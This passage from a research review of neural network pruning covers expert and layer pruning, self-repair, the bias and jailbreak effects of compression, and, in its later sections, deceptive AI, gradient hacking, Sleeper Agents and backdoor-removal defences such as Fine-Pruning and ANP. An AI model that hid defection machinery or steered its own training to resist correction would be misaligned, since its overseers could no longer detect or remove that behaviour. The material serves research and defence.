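Deleting half the experts left coding accuracy mostly intact but lowered multiple-choice accuracy a lot. When layers were deleted, by contrast, multiple-choice scores held up longest. In the two smaller models, mathematics fell by only about three points, while creative writing scores fell from 81.1 to 71.8 and from 83.9 to 75.4. Multi-turn tool use hardly changed in Qwen3-Coder but fell from 35.5% to 16.4% in Kimi-K2. The results also depended on the score used to choose which experts to delete. Deleting the half of Qwen3-Coder's experts that the router used least reduced its coding accuracy to 1%.

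The pruned models kept their coding ability partly because the calibration data consisted of code. When general web text was used for calibration instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the models got nothing right because they could not write coherent output. Multiple-choice scores improved only slightly with web text, so the choice of calibration data does not explain most of the multiple-choice loss. Exam questions on many subjects may draw on knowledge spread over many experts, which could explain the loss, but the experiments did not test this.

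*OMP-MoE* (2026), which uses a different selection method, also preserved the skill covered by its calibration data. When calibrated on mathematical data, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 89.8% on GSM8K after losing half its experts, compared with 89.1% before pruning.

Other results suggest that the choice of calibration data matters less. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) found that changing the subject of the calibration text replaced 22–30% of the selected experts, but replacing 25–27% of them changed final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Distillation after pruning may have removed some of the difference. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, varied sample was enough for general-purpose pruning of gpt-oss-20b, and that English text alone preserved performance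 across seven languages. A varied sample probably activates more of the experts than web prose does, which would reconcile this result with the collapse in coding.

### Direct and total effect

When an expert is missing, the router is designed to select another in its place. Transformers have no built-in replacement for a missing attention head, but later parts of the model often make up some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

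To measure it, they compare two effects on the logit of the right answer, the score from which the model computes that answer's probability. A component's **direct effect** is what its output adds to the logit, with every other component's output held fixed. Its **total effect** is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and everything after it reruns on the altered stream. Ablation scores such as $\Delta_i(D)$ measure a total effect on the loss instead of the logit.

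Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 2.0. When researchers remove it and run the model, the logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

$$\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

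The rest of the model has made up 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured a similar percentage in a real model in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention at a time by swapping in its output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. Around the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

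In the reported examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally suppress the model's leading answer also suppressed it less. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they prepare information for later layers to use.

This model was trained without unit dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. The researchers who first described backup heads, in GPT-2 small, had suspected that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair can arise without dropout, although dropout might still strengthen it. They speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor networks that still work despite the damage.

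Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed, in several model families and on ordinary training text. The repair was partial on average and varied widely. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore almost none of the lost effect at one token and more than all of it at another.

Part of the repair came from the model dividing the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger. In the example above, suppose the answer's logit was 10 before the head was removed, and the change in size multiplies the remaining 8 by 1.05. The logit is then $1.05 \times 8 = 8.4$, so rescaling restores 0.4 of the lost 2.0. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but describe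 the figure as a rough indication.

### Backups and released opposition

The remaining repair can come from a later component that starts doing the missing head's work, or from one that was working against the head and now stops. Both could produce the fall of 0.6 in the example. Leaving out the rescaling, the contributions to the answer's logit would be:

| | Head | Later component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
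| Backup, intact model | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Opposition, intact model | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Opposition, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a head supports an unwanted answer, it matters whether another component backs it up or opposes it. Removing a head that has a backup leaves most of the push towards that answer in place. If the other component opposes the head, removing the head eliminates the push, which was only 0.6 to begin with. Removing only the opposing component would raise the push to 2.0.

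Layers often seem to oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Scaling up the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and when the earlier layer's output was removed, the next layer could write some of the missing content. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout in those designs may be the reason, but they did not test this.

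Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that released opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They turned down the signal from these neurons in steps, rather than deleting them, until it matched the signal for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on should stay level and then rise at some point, but most of the later components they tested changed in a straight line. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons.

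The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the 52 are weak evidence of how common opposition is elsewhere. Some of the opposing components also began to support the right verdict once the main signal was weak enough, so in practice they could still act as backups.

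*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Part of this came from heads known to suppress copied words, which suppressed them less, and part came from rescaling. All the other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, some of which may come from MLPs reducing their opposition.

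### What compensation means for pruning

A component can contribute a lot even if ablating it has little effect. The head in the example adds 2.0 to the answer, but ablation would give it the same score as a head that adds 0.6 and has no repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove so many single heads without harm. They also note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will not usually hide the most important ones.

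Removing a component that produces a behaviour may also leave the behaviour in place. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model continue with "Mary". The margin between the two names' logits is 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Someone trying to remove this behaviour by deleting only the three main heads would therefore remove very little of it. The compensation happens as soon as the model runs, without any change to the remaining weights, so it is separate from relearning through further training.

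Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so even careful scoring of the intact model may miss it. Their method therefore ablates each remaining head twice, first with the main heads present and then with them removed, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for guessing. But it did no better than chance when it started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so it has to start from the right main heads.

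## What ordinary pruning changes besides size

A pruned network can keep nearly the same average score while its performance on a small group of cases gets much worse. Suppose 95% of cases are common and a model gets 96% of them right, while the other 5% are rare and it gets 80% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 96\% + 0.05 \times 80\% = 95.2\%$$

If pruning lowers accuracy on the rare cases to 60%, the model makes twice as many errors on them, but overall accuracy falls only to 94.2%. If accuracy on the common cases also rises by one point, overall accuracy is 95.15%, which barely reflects the extra errors on the rare cases.

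### Images that pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for damage of this kind in image classifiers. At each sparsity, they trained 30 networks from random starting weights, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. For every test image, they compared the most common label from the 30 pruned networks with the most common label from 30 unpruned networks. If the two labels differed, they called the image a "pruning identified exemplar". The method does not require the correct label, and using 30 networks makes the result depend less on random variation in a single training run.

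The table gives their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Affected classes | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
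| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some affected classes gained accuracy, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

The effect at 30% sparsity may be mostly noise. At the 5% significance threshold that Hooker and colleagues used, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes appear affected. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, which left accuracy at 76.65%, gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The figures for 70% and 90% sparsity are far higher.

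The changed images were also hard for unpruned networks, which got 39.81% of a sample of them right. This follows partly from the definition, since two different labels cannot both be correct. Better evidence that the images are unusual comes from 85 people who examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones had changed labels. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. Labeling the image required telling apart closely related categories, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the changed images and 9% of the others.

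*Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) objects that not every image found this way is a problem. A network that stops reproducing a wrong label has arguably improved. But pruning also made the networks worse at recognising degraded images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned networks on images with one kind of added noise, and by 8% on images with altered brightness.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) applied the same approach to groups of people, using networks that classified photographs of celebrities as showing blond or non-blond hair. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The share of non-blond men labelled blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for non-blond women. Hooker and colleagues link this to the training set, in which blond men made up 0.85% of the images and blond women 14%.

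Other error rates in the same experiment followed a different pattern. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes, from 2.37% to 2.95% for men and from 7.15% to 8.91% for women. The share of blond women the networks missed rose from 19% to 27%, a larger increase than for blond men, from 63% to 68%. The difference by age among men was clearer, with total error rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. Pruning therefore affected groups unevenly, but which group it harmed more depends partly on which errors are counted.

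### Fewer weights or more training

When pruning improves accuracy on new examples, this could be because the smaller network has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in its training set, or because of the further training that usually accompanies pruning.

In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022), Jin, Carbin and colleagues separated the effect of deleting weights from that of the extra training that comes with pruning. They trained full-size image classifiers for as many steps as the pruned ones, with the same learning rates, but deleted nothing. On standard datasets, these networks classified new images as well as the best pruned networks, or better. For the classifier VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, deleting weights made no measurable difference until about 99% of them were gone.

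Deletion did matter when many of the training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues gave 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images a random wrong label. Pruning VGG-16 to its best sparsity then improved its test results by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6% respectively. Extra training alone left test error 3.6% to 34.2% higher than pruning did.

The training losses suggest why. The unpruned VGG-16 had fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, and the losses differed by only 0.03 to 0.13. In the pruned networks they differed by 1.38 to 2.97, so these networks had largely stopped fitting the wrong labels while still fitting the right ones.

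Most of this benefit seems to come from having fewer weights, rather than from removing the particular weights that stored the wrong labels. Jin and colleagues also trained networks that were narrower from the start, and on the noisy data these networks' test errors were at most 2.1% worse than those of the pruned networks.

Jin and colleagues argue that the uneven damage Hooker and colleagues found is also an effect of smaller size in general, and that the damage appears only at relatively high sparsities. Their evidence is indirect, because they grouped training examples by influence on training, not by sex or age. Still, the benefit and the damage may have the same cause. Mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones are both exceptions to the patterns in the rest of the data, and a network with too few weights to store every exception will lose some of each kind. Pruning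 might also remove an unwanted behaviour that was an exception in the training data, but probably not one that was common throughout the data.

### Removing the weaker parts of a matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, improved language models by removing information without any further training, so extra training cannot explain their results. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), does not set individual weights to zero. It starts by writing a weight matrix as a sum:

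$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term detects one direction in the input, $v_i$, and writes one direction to the output, $u_i$. Its strength, $\sigma_i$, is called a singular value. LASER keeps the strongest terms and drops the rest. If a matrix has three terms with strengths 10, 3 and 1, keeping only the first preserves $100/110$, or 91%, of the sum of the squared weights.

Reducing one matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.1% to 24.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, Llama 2 7B improved from 50.5% to 56.2%, but GPT-J improved by less than a point and RoBERTa not at all. Reducing matrices in early layers hurt performance, and most of the gains came from MLPs in later layers.

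The facts that GPT-J recovered were mostly ones that seldom appeared in its training data. Before the change, it had often answered questions about them with a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weaker terms carry competing answers, and that the model produces a generic word when these conflict with the stronger terms. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes such words to simple association, since "the" often follows "in" regardless of the question. Removing the association lets the model answer from the context.

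LASER therefore removed something that harmed accuracy, but choosing what to remove required known answers. For each model and task, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, matrix and amount of reduction, chose the one that scored best on a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Ali and colleagues similarly used known answers to find their detrimental neurons. Dropping the terms also raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, so they were of some use elsewhere.

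*Decomposed Trust* reports that compressing models by rank reduction, without choosing the matrices for a particular task, generally made them more robust to adversarial inputs but less fair. The compression also weakened their protection of personal information that came up during a conversation.

### Bias and toxicity in pruned language models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) was an early broad evaluation of compressed language models. Hong, Duan and colleagues pruned three 13-billion-parameter models to 50% sparsity, keeping two weights in every group of four, without retraining. The table shows how many points each score changed after pruning with Wanda. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a positive number under "Toxicity" means less toxic output.

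| Model | MMLU | Ethics | Fairness | Toxicity | Privacy | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | −17.9 | −31.8 | +6.2 | −31.7 | −14.7 | −5.0 |
| Llama 2 | −21.0 | −17.8 | −4.4 | +3.4 | +3.9 | +39.7 |
| Vicuna | −19.0 | +22.3 | +28.1 | +12.4 | −10.5 | −38.0 |

General ability fell in all three models after pruning, but each of the remaining scores rose in at least one model and fell in at least one. Storing each weight with half as many bits (quantization) saved about as much memory as pruning and changed nearly every score by less than 3 points.

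Some of the apparent improvements may result from damage caused by pruning. Hong and colleagues count any answer outside the expected set as a refusal, even if the model failed to understand the question. The privacy test treats a refusal as safe, so a model can score better on it because it has become less able to answer.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) distinguishes toxic text from representational harm, such as assuming that a programmer is a man. According to Rath and Maliakkal's summary in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), it found that models produce less toxic text but more representational harm after pruning. That matches Vicuna's results in the table but not those of either Llama 2 model.

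Rath and Maliakkal tested three models on questions that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a question might mention an old person and a young person and ask which one is forgetful, without giving evidence about either. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and one of the two wrong answers matches a stereotype. Random guessing among the three options would pick the stereotype 33.3% of the time. The table shows results for pruning with Wanda.

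| Model | Perplexity, original | 50% removed | 70% removed | Stereotyped answers, original | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to whether pruning increased stereotyped answers. At 50% sparsity, Mistral's perplexity hardly changed, but the model gave stereotyped answers nearly twice as often as before pruning, and far more often than it would have by guessing. The increase appeared in all five categories tested: age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Gemma's perplexity rose by almost half, but its rate of stereotyped answers did not change.

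Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda, calibrated on ordinary web text, keeps the weights needed for fluent writing and removes those through which later training had taught the model to withhold judgement. They did not test this, and it would also have to explain why Gemma and Phi showed no such change at 50%.

They also report that at 70% sparsity, 47–59% of the questions on which a model had never given a stereotyped answer became biased. Much of this could be guessing. Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time, "cannot tell" 33.7% of the time, and the third option about as often. A question counted as newly biased if at least one of five sampled answers was stereotyped. Five independent random guesses would meet this test 87% of the time, and five identical guesses 33% of the time, so guessing could produce the reported range without any new preference for stereotypes. The model still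 no longer reliably says that it cannot tell, which is a harm in itself.

An average over groups can hide bias too. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compared 11 pruning and quantization methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They found cases where the overall bias score stayed stable because stereotyped answers became more common for some demographic groups and less common for others. Pruning methods can also be designed to account for bias directly. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) reports that its method led to fewer unsafe responses than ordinary SparseGPT in three model families.

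### Facts lost and kept

Wu and colleagues also tested whether compressed models lose accuracy on rare facts first, as the image results might suggest. The models still answered questions about well-known people and things more accurately than questions about obscure ones. But under heavier compression, they tended to lose a larger share of their original accuracy on the well-known facts. A fall from 50% to 40%, for instance, is a loss of 20% of the original accuracy, whereas a fall from 20% to 17% is a loss of 15%.

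This conflicts with the simple rule that pruning sacrifices whatever is rare, and so do the LASER results, where accuracy improved most on rare facts. But the studies measure different things. An obscure fact that a model can still recall may be stored firmly, while the images whose classifications changed in Hooker and colleagues' study were already difficult for the unpruned networks. How rare something is in the training data may matter less than how securely the network has learned it, though none of these studies tested that directly.

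After losing a fact, the models in Wu and colleagues' tests often gave a wrong answer with moderate or high confidence, so a user would have little warning of the loss. Pruned models seem to perform better when the prompt contains the facts they need. Jaiswal (2024), in *Compressing LLMs*, found that models with at least half their weights removed remained robust at retrieving and summarising information from the prompt.

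### Refusing harmful requests

The evidence on refusals also conflicts. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that removing 10–30% of the weights made chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. Removing more made the models less safe. In the model that improved most, refusal rates rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harmful request, while Mistral Instruct v0.2 improved very little. The paper attributes the gain to regularisation and reports that the pruned models were less distracted by the cover stories in the jailbreak prompts.

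*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found no such gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 20% sparsity. The last column gives the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Pruning method | Weights removed | Successful jailbreaks | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.7% | 71.2% |
| Magnitude | 20% | 8.0% | 68.2% |
| Wanda | 20% | 9.3% | 70.4% |
| SparseGPT | 20% | 9.0% | 69.5% |
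| Magnitude | 50% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 17.3% | 58.1% |
| SparseGPT, two in every four | 50% | 25.0% | 42.1% |

The differences at 20% are small. At 50%, SparseGPT more than doubled the rate of successful jailbreaks, and its two-in-four version more than tripled it. Magnitude pruning at 50% appears to have made the model safer, but that version also scored zero on coding and mathematics. It had probably become too damaged to follow many instructions, whether harmful or harmless.

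Pruning may damage small models more than large ones. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that a 2-billion-parameter model became less robust to jailbreaks after magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity and after Wanda pruning at 50%. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's limited redundancy.

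The Qwen figures come from a model nobody had tampered with, but compression can also trigger planted behaviour that the full model does not show.

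## Rarely used parts: hidden behaviour and backdoors

If an unwanted behaviour appears only in rare circumstances, the parts of the network that produce it may be inactive the rest of the time. Someone could then remove the behaviour without knowing what it was, by deleting the parts that ordinary inputs never activate. AI safety writers have discussed this idea for behaviour that a network might develop by itself, and security researchers have tested it on deliberately planted backdoors.

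### Penalising gates that rarely switch

*Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the idea to deceptive models. A deceptive model has a goal its makers did not intend. It behaves well when it detects that it is in training, then pursues its own goal after deployment. The notes argue that such a model needs machinery to specify when and how to defect, and that this machinery must stay inactive throughout training, because otherwise the model would have scored badly and training would have moved on to a better one.

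The proposal is for boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. Let $p_i(1)$ be the fraction of training examples on which gate $i$ outputs 1, and $p_i(0)$ the fraction on which it outputs 0. Circuits then get a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i\sum_{j\in\{0,1\}} p_i(j)\ln p_i(j)\right)$$

This is a prior, a preference among circuits before considering how well they perform. A gate multiplies a circuit's weight by 1 if it never changes, by 1.06 if it is on for 1% of examples, and by 2 if it is on for half of them.

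The formula also penalises useful parts that the training data seldom calls on. If an image classifier sees many cats and few dogs, a separate circuit for recognising dogs will rarely switch on. The notes therefore prefer a second version:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i\sum_{j\in\{0,1\}} p_i(j)^m\right)$$

With $m = 20$, a gate that never changes multiplies the weight by 0.37. The factor is 0.44 for a gate that is on for 1% of examples, 0.89 for 10% and almost exactly 1 for 50%. A larger $m$ brings the factor close to 1 for more rarely used gates too. The aim is to leave a gate alone once it has produced each output at least $q$ times in $N$ examples. The value suggested in the notes, about $\log(N/q)$, is too small for this. If $N/q$ is 20, the logarithm is 3, and a gate that is on for 5% of examples adds −0.86 to the exponent, close to the −1 for a gate that never changes. The formula works as intended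 only if $m$ is several times $N/q$.

### Use it or lose it

A commenter suggested that ordinary weight decay might already remove unused circuits, and called this "use it or lose it". In a network with residual connections, a working circuit needs weights of some size. If those weights do nothing to reduce the training loss, no gradient counteracts the decay, and they shrink towards zero.

Weight decay shrinks idle weights more the longer training lasts. In a common form, each step multiplies an idle weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an idle weight keeps 97% of its size after 1,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Weight decay could therefore remove parts that sat idle through a long pre-training run, but it would barely weaken a backdoor during a short round of fine-tuning.

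Dropout does not add to this pressure. Dropping a unit that outputs zero on all the training data changes nothing, so in the linear calculation the unit incurs no penalty, however large its weights are. If an unwanted behaviour is active during training and lowers the loss, dropout favours spreading it over several units, as in the duplicate-unit example, which makes it harder to delete.

### Hidden behaviour without idle parts

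All of these methods depend on the unwanted machinery being idle, and it may not be. The notes raise the possibility that a network could check whether it is still in training at a different place for each input, so that no single gate stands out. The commenter asked why training would produce this, since the machinery for moving the check would also take up weights. The reply in the *Training Trace Priors* discussion described a hypothetical network that works as an interpreter, in which each group of layers carries out one line of a program in an internal language. If the program contains a loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others, the line with the check falls on different layers for different inputs. Those layers also carry out useful lines, so no layer is idle and weight decay has nothing to remove.

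Another commenter pointed out that an unwanted behaviour may not need a separate part of the network. A model trained only on sums of single digits in ascending order, such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 5, might answer 10 + 2 correctly by using exactly the same algorithm it used in training. Deception could arise in the same way, when the model applies a useful algorithm to a new kind of input. Weight decay would preserve such an algorithm because the algorithm lowers the training loss.

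A penalty on rare use can also remove rare skills along with unwanted behaviours. If a skill comes up fewer than $q$ times in training, its gates look just like those of a hidden defection. Ordinary pruning similarly harms image classifiers' performance on rare cases.

Looking at pairs of gates would catch some ways of evading the penalty, such as a circuit built from two mirrored halves in which every gate is on exactly half the time. But penalising combinations that never occur would also discourage harmless redundancy, because two gates that do the same job are always on or off together.

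Moving from circuits to neural networks adds another difficulty, because a network with random starting weights already breaks the rule. Its activations have no reason to be balanced, so it may have to get around the penalty before it can learn anything. If so, by the time the network was capable of deception, the penalty would no longer distinguish a deceptive network from an honest one. The notes accept much of this criticism and claim only that the penalty gives a small push away from deception.

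### Could a network protect a part from training?

Weight decay and fine-tuning can only help if training can change the unwanted part. A deceptive network might deliberately behave in ways that steer its own updates, which is called *gradient hacking*. For example, its performance might collapse whenever its goal changed, so that gradient descent would not change the goal.

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a discussion on the chat server of EleutherAI, an AI research group, in which participants tried to build a gradient-hacking network by hand. Their design had an honest subnetwork that did the assigned task and a malicious one with another goal. A third mechanism spoiled the honest subnetwork's output unless the malicious subnetwork improved at its own goal. The goal and the mechanism had to stay fixed while letting gradients through to the malicious subnetwork. The participants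 found neither a working example nor a proof that one is impossible.

An easy way to shield part of a network from gradients is to multiply its output by zero, but the part then cannot influence anything else during training, including the updates. A dormant component is in the same position. Gradient descent leaves it unchanged, but it cannot counteract weight decay or prevent its own deletion.

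One participant suggested redundancy as protection. If two pieces of logic each produce the same result, changing a weight in one of them might not affect the output, so its gradient would be close to zero. The reply was a short proof. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the outputs of the two copies and $C(f_1, f_2)$ a smooth function that combines them. For neither copy to receive a gradient when they agree, both partial derivatives of $C$ must be zero whenever $f_1 = f_2$. Now let $g(x) = C(x, x)$. By the chain rule,

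$$\frac{dg}{dx} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_1} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_2} = 0$$

so $g$ is constant, and the combined output is the same whatever the two copies compute, provided that they agree. Copies protected in this way cannot do anything. The participant who proposed redundancy answered that the idea did not require a dedicated combining function, and the discussion left the disagreement open.

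If the proof applies, having redundant copies of a behaviour protects it better from pruning than from gradient descent. Deleting one of two copies may change nothing because the other can take over, as backup attention heads do, but gradient descent can adjust both copies in the same step.

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports another failed attempt to build toy examples by hand, but says the failure may reflect a lack of creativity. These attempts suggest that such protection is unlikely to arise easily, but only a few people have tried to design it by hand, and their failures are limited evidence about what training could produce in a large network.

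A planted backdoor can survive further training even when nothing has been done to protect it. Researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors could survive this training and were most persistent in the largest models. Training on adversarial prompts could even teach a model to recognise its trigger better. The researchers called this an existence proof that deception might be hard to remove, not evidence that it always would be.

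### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied image and speech classifiers whose backdoors used neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger. Such a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data because the dormant neurons output zero, so they receive no gradient and keep their weights.

Their defence removes these neurons first. It has three steps:

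1. Run clean examples through the network and record each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in its input.)
2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean examples falls below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean examples.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, which disabled the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Finally, it removed neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. This is close to what the idle-machinery argument predicts.

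The table shows the attack success rate after each defence, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still works. "Pruning only" stops once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

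Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points on traffic signs and lowered it by at most 0.2 points on the other two tasks. The traffic-sign backdoor was harder to remove partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, while the other two backdoors had to produce a particular wrong answer. The face recognition result does not fit the explanation well, because fine-tuning alone should not have removed the backdoor if its neurons had received no gradient at all.

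The backdoors stopped working only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell when this happens, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs drops.

Liu and colleagues also found that pruning alone does not stop a backdoor placed in neurons that clean inputs activate. Fine-tuning can change those neurons, because clean data gives them gradients. Fine-pruning reduced the success rate of these backdoors to 0% for faces and speech and 36.6% for traffic signs. A defender therefore cannot assume that a backdoor uses neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, as the backdoors in the main experiment did.

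### Finding neurons that are easy to switch on

Average activation cannot distinguish a backdoor neuron from one that has low activation for some other reason. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that do damage when small changes to the network make them more active.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero on a clean image if its weighted inputs add up to 0.5 and its bias is −0.6, because the sum is −0.1. If its weights grow by 40% and its bias shrinks in size by 40%, the sum becomes $0.7 - 0.36 = 0.34$ and the neuron switches on. If the neuron belongs to a backdoor, the network may now give the attacker's chosen answer even though the image contains no trigger.

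Wu and Wang changed the neurons of two backdoored networks and a clean one to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible, within a fixed limit on the changes. At every limit they tested, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one, mostly by assigning images to the attacker's chosen class. The clean network mainly misclassified images as a different class.

Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), learns a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for every neuron by solving

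$$\min_{m}\left[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\, L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the neurons' weights and constants, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes to them, each limited to 0.4 in either direction. The $\alpha$ term rewards accuracy in normal use, and the other rewards accuracy under the worst changes. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the other term had more influence. They then deleted every neuron whose mask value ended below 0.2 and did no fine-tuning afterwards.

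They tested the method on ResNet-18 image classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, giving every defence the same 500 clean images. The table shows averages over the six backdoors and the highest success rate any backdoor kept.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success, average | Attack success, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 90.5% | 12.4% | 47.2% |
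| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 87.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% | 65.4% |
| ANP | 92.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Fine-pruning did much worse on some of these backdoors than in the 2018 experiments. Wu and Wang say this is because it uses a simple ranking and prunes only the last convolutional layer, while ANP considers neurons throughout the network. On one backdoor, ANP deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, about 5%.

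Another test suggests that ordinary use does not clearly reveal these neurons. Wu and Wang learned masks on clean images without the worst-case changes, optimizing only for normal accuracy. No mask value came close to zero. Deleting more than 5% of neurons in order of these values disabled the backdoor but also sharply reduced clean accuracy, because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with useful ones.

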